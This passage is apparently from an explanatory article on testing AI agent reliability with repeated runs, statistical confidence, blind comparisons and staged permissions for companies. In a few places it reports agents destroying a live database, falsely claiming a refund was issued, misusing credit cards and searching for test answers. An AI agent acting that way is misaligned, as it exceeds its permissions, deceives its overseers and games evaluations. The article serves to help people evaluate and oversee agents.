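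pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *c*. The tester then averages over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on four of five attempts. Its pass^1 is 80%, but only six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain no failure, so its pass^2 is 60%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an early subject of the test, fell from 61% on one attempt at the retail tasks to 25% on eight.

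Newer models still score lower when they must succeed on every attempt. Besides the business tasks, the table includes *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which covers auditing, and *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google DeepMind test of questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* involves no agents or tools, and it spreads 16 attempts over four versions of each question.

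| Test | Model | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks (20 attempts) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Auditing (8 attempts) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |
| Easy questions (16 attempts) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

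GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 appear to perform about equally well on a single attempt at the business tasks, but over 20 attempts, GPT-6 Astra was consistently right on more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. In auditing, GPT-6 Astra did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on one attempt but worse over eight.

An agent's consistency is useful only to a buyer who knows which tasks it solves consistently. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming test with five attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 15 tasks on every attempt and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 9, but Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once (47 to 36). *ExpertCrowd-SWE* recommends Opus 5.5 to users who can check several attempts and GPT-6 Astra to users who need a single attempt to be right. The second recommendation is doubtful because a single attempt by Opus 5.5 was fully right slightly more often (26.6% against 23.4%). GPT-6 Astra is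 the better choice for those users only if they can tell which tasks it always solves.

Repeated runs can identify those tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of the 507 business tasks on all 20 attempts, 106 on none and the other 160 on some. With the same 66.5% chance on every task, it probably would not have solved any of them 20 times out of 20. A company with these results could consider letting the agent do work like the 241 unreviewed, keep work like the 106 for its staff, and review what the agent does on the rest. It should still be careful with the 241, since an agent that fails a task 14% of the time has a 5% chance of solving it 20 times in a row.

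### Are agents becoming more consistent?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. They also reworded the requests, made the agents' tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. They used the results to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

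The models' accuracy climbed steadily over those two years, but their overall reliability score rose only slightly. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so a more expensive model may not be more consistent.

However, the Princeton group designed its measures to be independent of how often an agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, while one that fails every time scores 1. The smaller models may therefore owe some of their consistency to failing the same tasks every time. The slow rise in the overall score means that users can't predict an agent's behaviour much better than they could two years ago, though agents may complete more tasks.

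### How many test runs are enough?

Modest failure rates compound over a long job. An agent that completes 90% of tasks correctly will complete five independent tasks in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To complete all five 90% of the time, it would have to succeed on about 98% of individual tasks.

An agent can also pass every test run even though it sometimes fails. If it fails 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 runs without a failure. A company that sees 300 clean runs can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure, which statisticians call the rule of three.

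That may not be good enough for severe failures. Suppose a severe failure would cost $10,000 and a $5 check would always catch it. The company should then skip the check only if such failures happen less than once in 2,000 tasks. To show that by testing, it would need 6,000 runs without one. Most companies would do better to make the failure impossible, or cheaper, by denying the agent permission to delete records and keeping backups it can't reach.

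Ordinary failures are easier to test for. Twenty-nine successes in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 90% of the time, but an agent that is 95% reliable would achieve this only 23% of the time. A longer test is fairer to good agents. With 200 independent runs, the company can allow up to 12 failures at the same confidence level, and a 95% reliable agent will pass about four times in five. The company has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because if it repeats the test until the agent passes, even a poor agent will eventually pass.

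These calculations assume that failures are independent, but often they aren't. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden cause of success or failure, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as it would be if they were independent. For example, if an agent with a 90% success rate on each task fails only when a shared login has expired, five tasks will succeed or fail together, so all five will succeed 90% of the time rather than 59%.

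A test is less informative, though, when its runs repeat the same or similar tasks. Suppose the 300 clean runs came from 60 tasks that the agent attempted five times each. If success depends entirely on the task, the company has 60 observations rather than 300, and the failure rate on new tasks could be as high as 5%. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis agents, allows for this by grouping reworded versions of the same scenario when it calculates margins of error.

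A test can also mislead if its tasks are easier than the real work. An agent that succeeds on 95% of routine requests and 60% of awkward ones would score 93% on a test in which 5% of the requests are awkward. If awkward requests make up 30% of the company's work, the agent's real success rate would be below 85%. More runs of the same test would not reveal the problem, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the success rate on the wrong mix of tasks.

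### A procedure for a company

The company should start with a sample of its own past tasks that includes awkward ones as often as they usually occur. Before running the test, someone should check that the answer key is correct. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

A buyer should test the agent on the plan the company intends to use, with the same model, effort setting, instructions and connected tools, because results from another configuration may not carry over. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the share of questions for which Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered every version correctly every time was 35% at low effort and 68% at maximum effort. But *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that more effort reduced accuracy in most of the runs that compared effort settings, so a company can't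 assume that a higher setting will help.

Buyers should test the agent on a copy of the company's systems that contains no working passwords for the live ones. PocketOS lost its database to an agent that was supposed to be working in a test environment. Graders should check the records the agent leaves rather than its closing message, because an agent may report that it issued a refund when the ledger shows that it didn't. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes this approach for the business tasks.

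#### Comparing tiers blind

The buyer should run the same tasks on a cheaper plan and hide from the graders which plan produced each result. A grader who knows that one agent costs $200 a month may excuse its mistakes. Removing the product names may not be enough, since graders can recognize a paid model if it writes longer answers. Checking the final records against a fixed list of requirements reduces the effect of a grader's guess.

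Suppose both agents attempt the same 200 different tasks. Both succeed on 150 and both fail on 24. The expensive agent alone succeeds on 18 and the cheap one alone on 8, so their scores are 84% and 79%. McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to compare agents' settings, considers only the 26 tasks on which the two agents' results differ. Chance would split those tasks at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, so the company has some, but not strong, evidence that the expensive agent is better.

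Small leads in published tests deserve the same caution. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that manage customer records, Gemini 3.8 Flash led Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555, and the researchers ran two more rounds to see whether the order would hold. On the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% and its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, but the margins of error overlap.

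Even if the expensive agent clearly did better, the buyer would learn only which plan to buy, not whether the agent can act unreviewed. In the example, neither agent reaches the 90% at which the company could stop checking.

#### Recording severe failures

Before the test, the company should list the failures it would consider severe, such as paying the wrong supplier or exposing a customer's data, and report them separately from the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging would barely lower the score of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

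Graders will miss some of these failures if they check only whether the agent finished the task. When Narayanan and other researchers inspected the logs of agents booking flights, they found agents misusing credit cards. They also found agents that searched the internet for the test instead of solving it. A company can avoid the second failure by using its own unpublished tasks, but it still has to read at least some of the logs.

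#### Widening permissions in steps

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from an isolated trial to live work, with stricter minimums for agents that have more autonomy. The thresholds below are only illustrative and are based on the earlier example, in which the agent has to be right more than 90% of the time.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it takes to move on |
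|---|---|---|
| Trial | Attempt past tasks on copied systems | At most 12 failures in 200 tasks, none of them severe |
| Drafts | Prepare real work that a person approves | A similar failure rate on 200 real tasks |
| Reversible actions | Make changes that staff can undo, while someone checks a random tenth | Several months without a severe failure or a rise in ordinary ones |
| Irreversible actions | Send messages or payments up to a fixed limit | The company raises the limit gradually |

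An agent could be at a different stage for each kind of task. It might update bookings on its own while a person still approves every refund.

Random checks let the company track the agent's success rate after full review ends. If the agent does 1,000 tasks a month, checking a tenth of them costs $500 instead of $5,000. If the success rate fell from 95% to 85%, the expected number of failures in the sample would rise from 5 to 15, and someone would probably notice within a month.

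The company should write down its thresholds before it sees any results, because a manager who sees a score of 87% after months of preparation may be tempted to decide that it is close enough. In the disclosure experiments, accuracy figures helped people choose better AI systems, but even fully informed participants didn't delegate the right amount. No study appears to have shown people repeated-run results and then measured how much autonomy they gave an agent.

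#### Retesting after updates

A newer model can be worse at a company's work. On the business tasks, the share of successful attempts fell from 65% with GPT-5.4 to 62% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 58% with GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the three. Customers also don't always choose when to switch models. While DeepMind was preparing *Humanity's First Exam*, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

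An update can make an agent less reliable on some tasks without changing its average score. Suppose an agent consistently solved 90 of 100 test tasks before an update and still solves 90 afterwards, but has gained eight tasks and lost eight others. McNemar's test would show no overall change, but the company would be letting the agent act unreviewed on eight tasks it no longer does consistently. The company should return the agent to drafting until someone has checked which results changed.

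### Who should run the tests?

Vendors can test most cheaply, since one set of results serves every customer, and they know when a model is about to change. But they also choose the tasks and decide what to publish. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that a vendor's test need not favour the vendor. DeepMind had one of Google's own models grade the answers, but OpenAI's models still took the top two places. When DeepMind had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, Claude flagged only 3% as possibly right. Buyers can assess the test because DeepMind explained its method in detail, but they can't check most of the questions. DeepMind keeps about four-fifths of them private to stop developers from training models on them.

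Independent testers have less reason to flatter a product. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* covers fields such as finance and software, and the company runs all its own evaluations. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* publishes the group's results and recommends regular retesting. But outside testers rarely have a customer's tasks or exact configuration, and someone has to pay them. Narayanan puts the cost of 21,730 runs across nine models at about $40,000, less than $2 per run, but testers have to spend more whenever vendors release new models.

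Vendors' money can compromise an independent test if it gives them control over what the tester publishes. For example, a legal AI company took part in a Vals AI study and then withheld its results. Support without such control is less worrying. OpenAI and Google gave Rabanser and colleagues free computing credits, and their paper still describes poor consistency as a problem for every vendor, including those two. A tester that accepts a vendor's money should commit in advance to publishing whatever it finds.

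Customers can test the right tasks, but many lack the time or expertise. Computing is usually a small part of the cost. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), 85 attempts at engineering problems with Claude Opus 5 cost $38.54 or $74.15, depending on the software that ran the model. At those rates, 200 runs would cost between $90 and $175. Paying a person $5 to grade each run would add $1,000.

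A small firm might never recover the cost of the test. In the earlier example, a company that stops checking a 95% reliable agent saves $2.50 a task, so it would need about 450 unchecked tasks to pay for the test. A firm with 50 such tasks a month would take nine months, and the vendor might well replace the model before then.

Small firms can test an agent more cheaply, because they are presumably reviewing its work already. If the reviewer records each task, the result and any correction, 200 reviewed tasks become a test at almost no extra cost. The record will be too favourable if the reviewer has started approving everything, so a second person should recheck a few tasks at random. Firms in the same trade could also pool their records if they use the same model and settings. Twenty accountants with ten reviewed tax returns each would have 200 between them, enough to judge an agent that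 none could afford to test alone.
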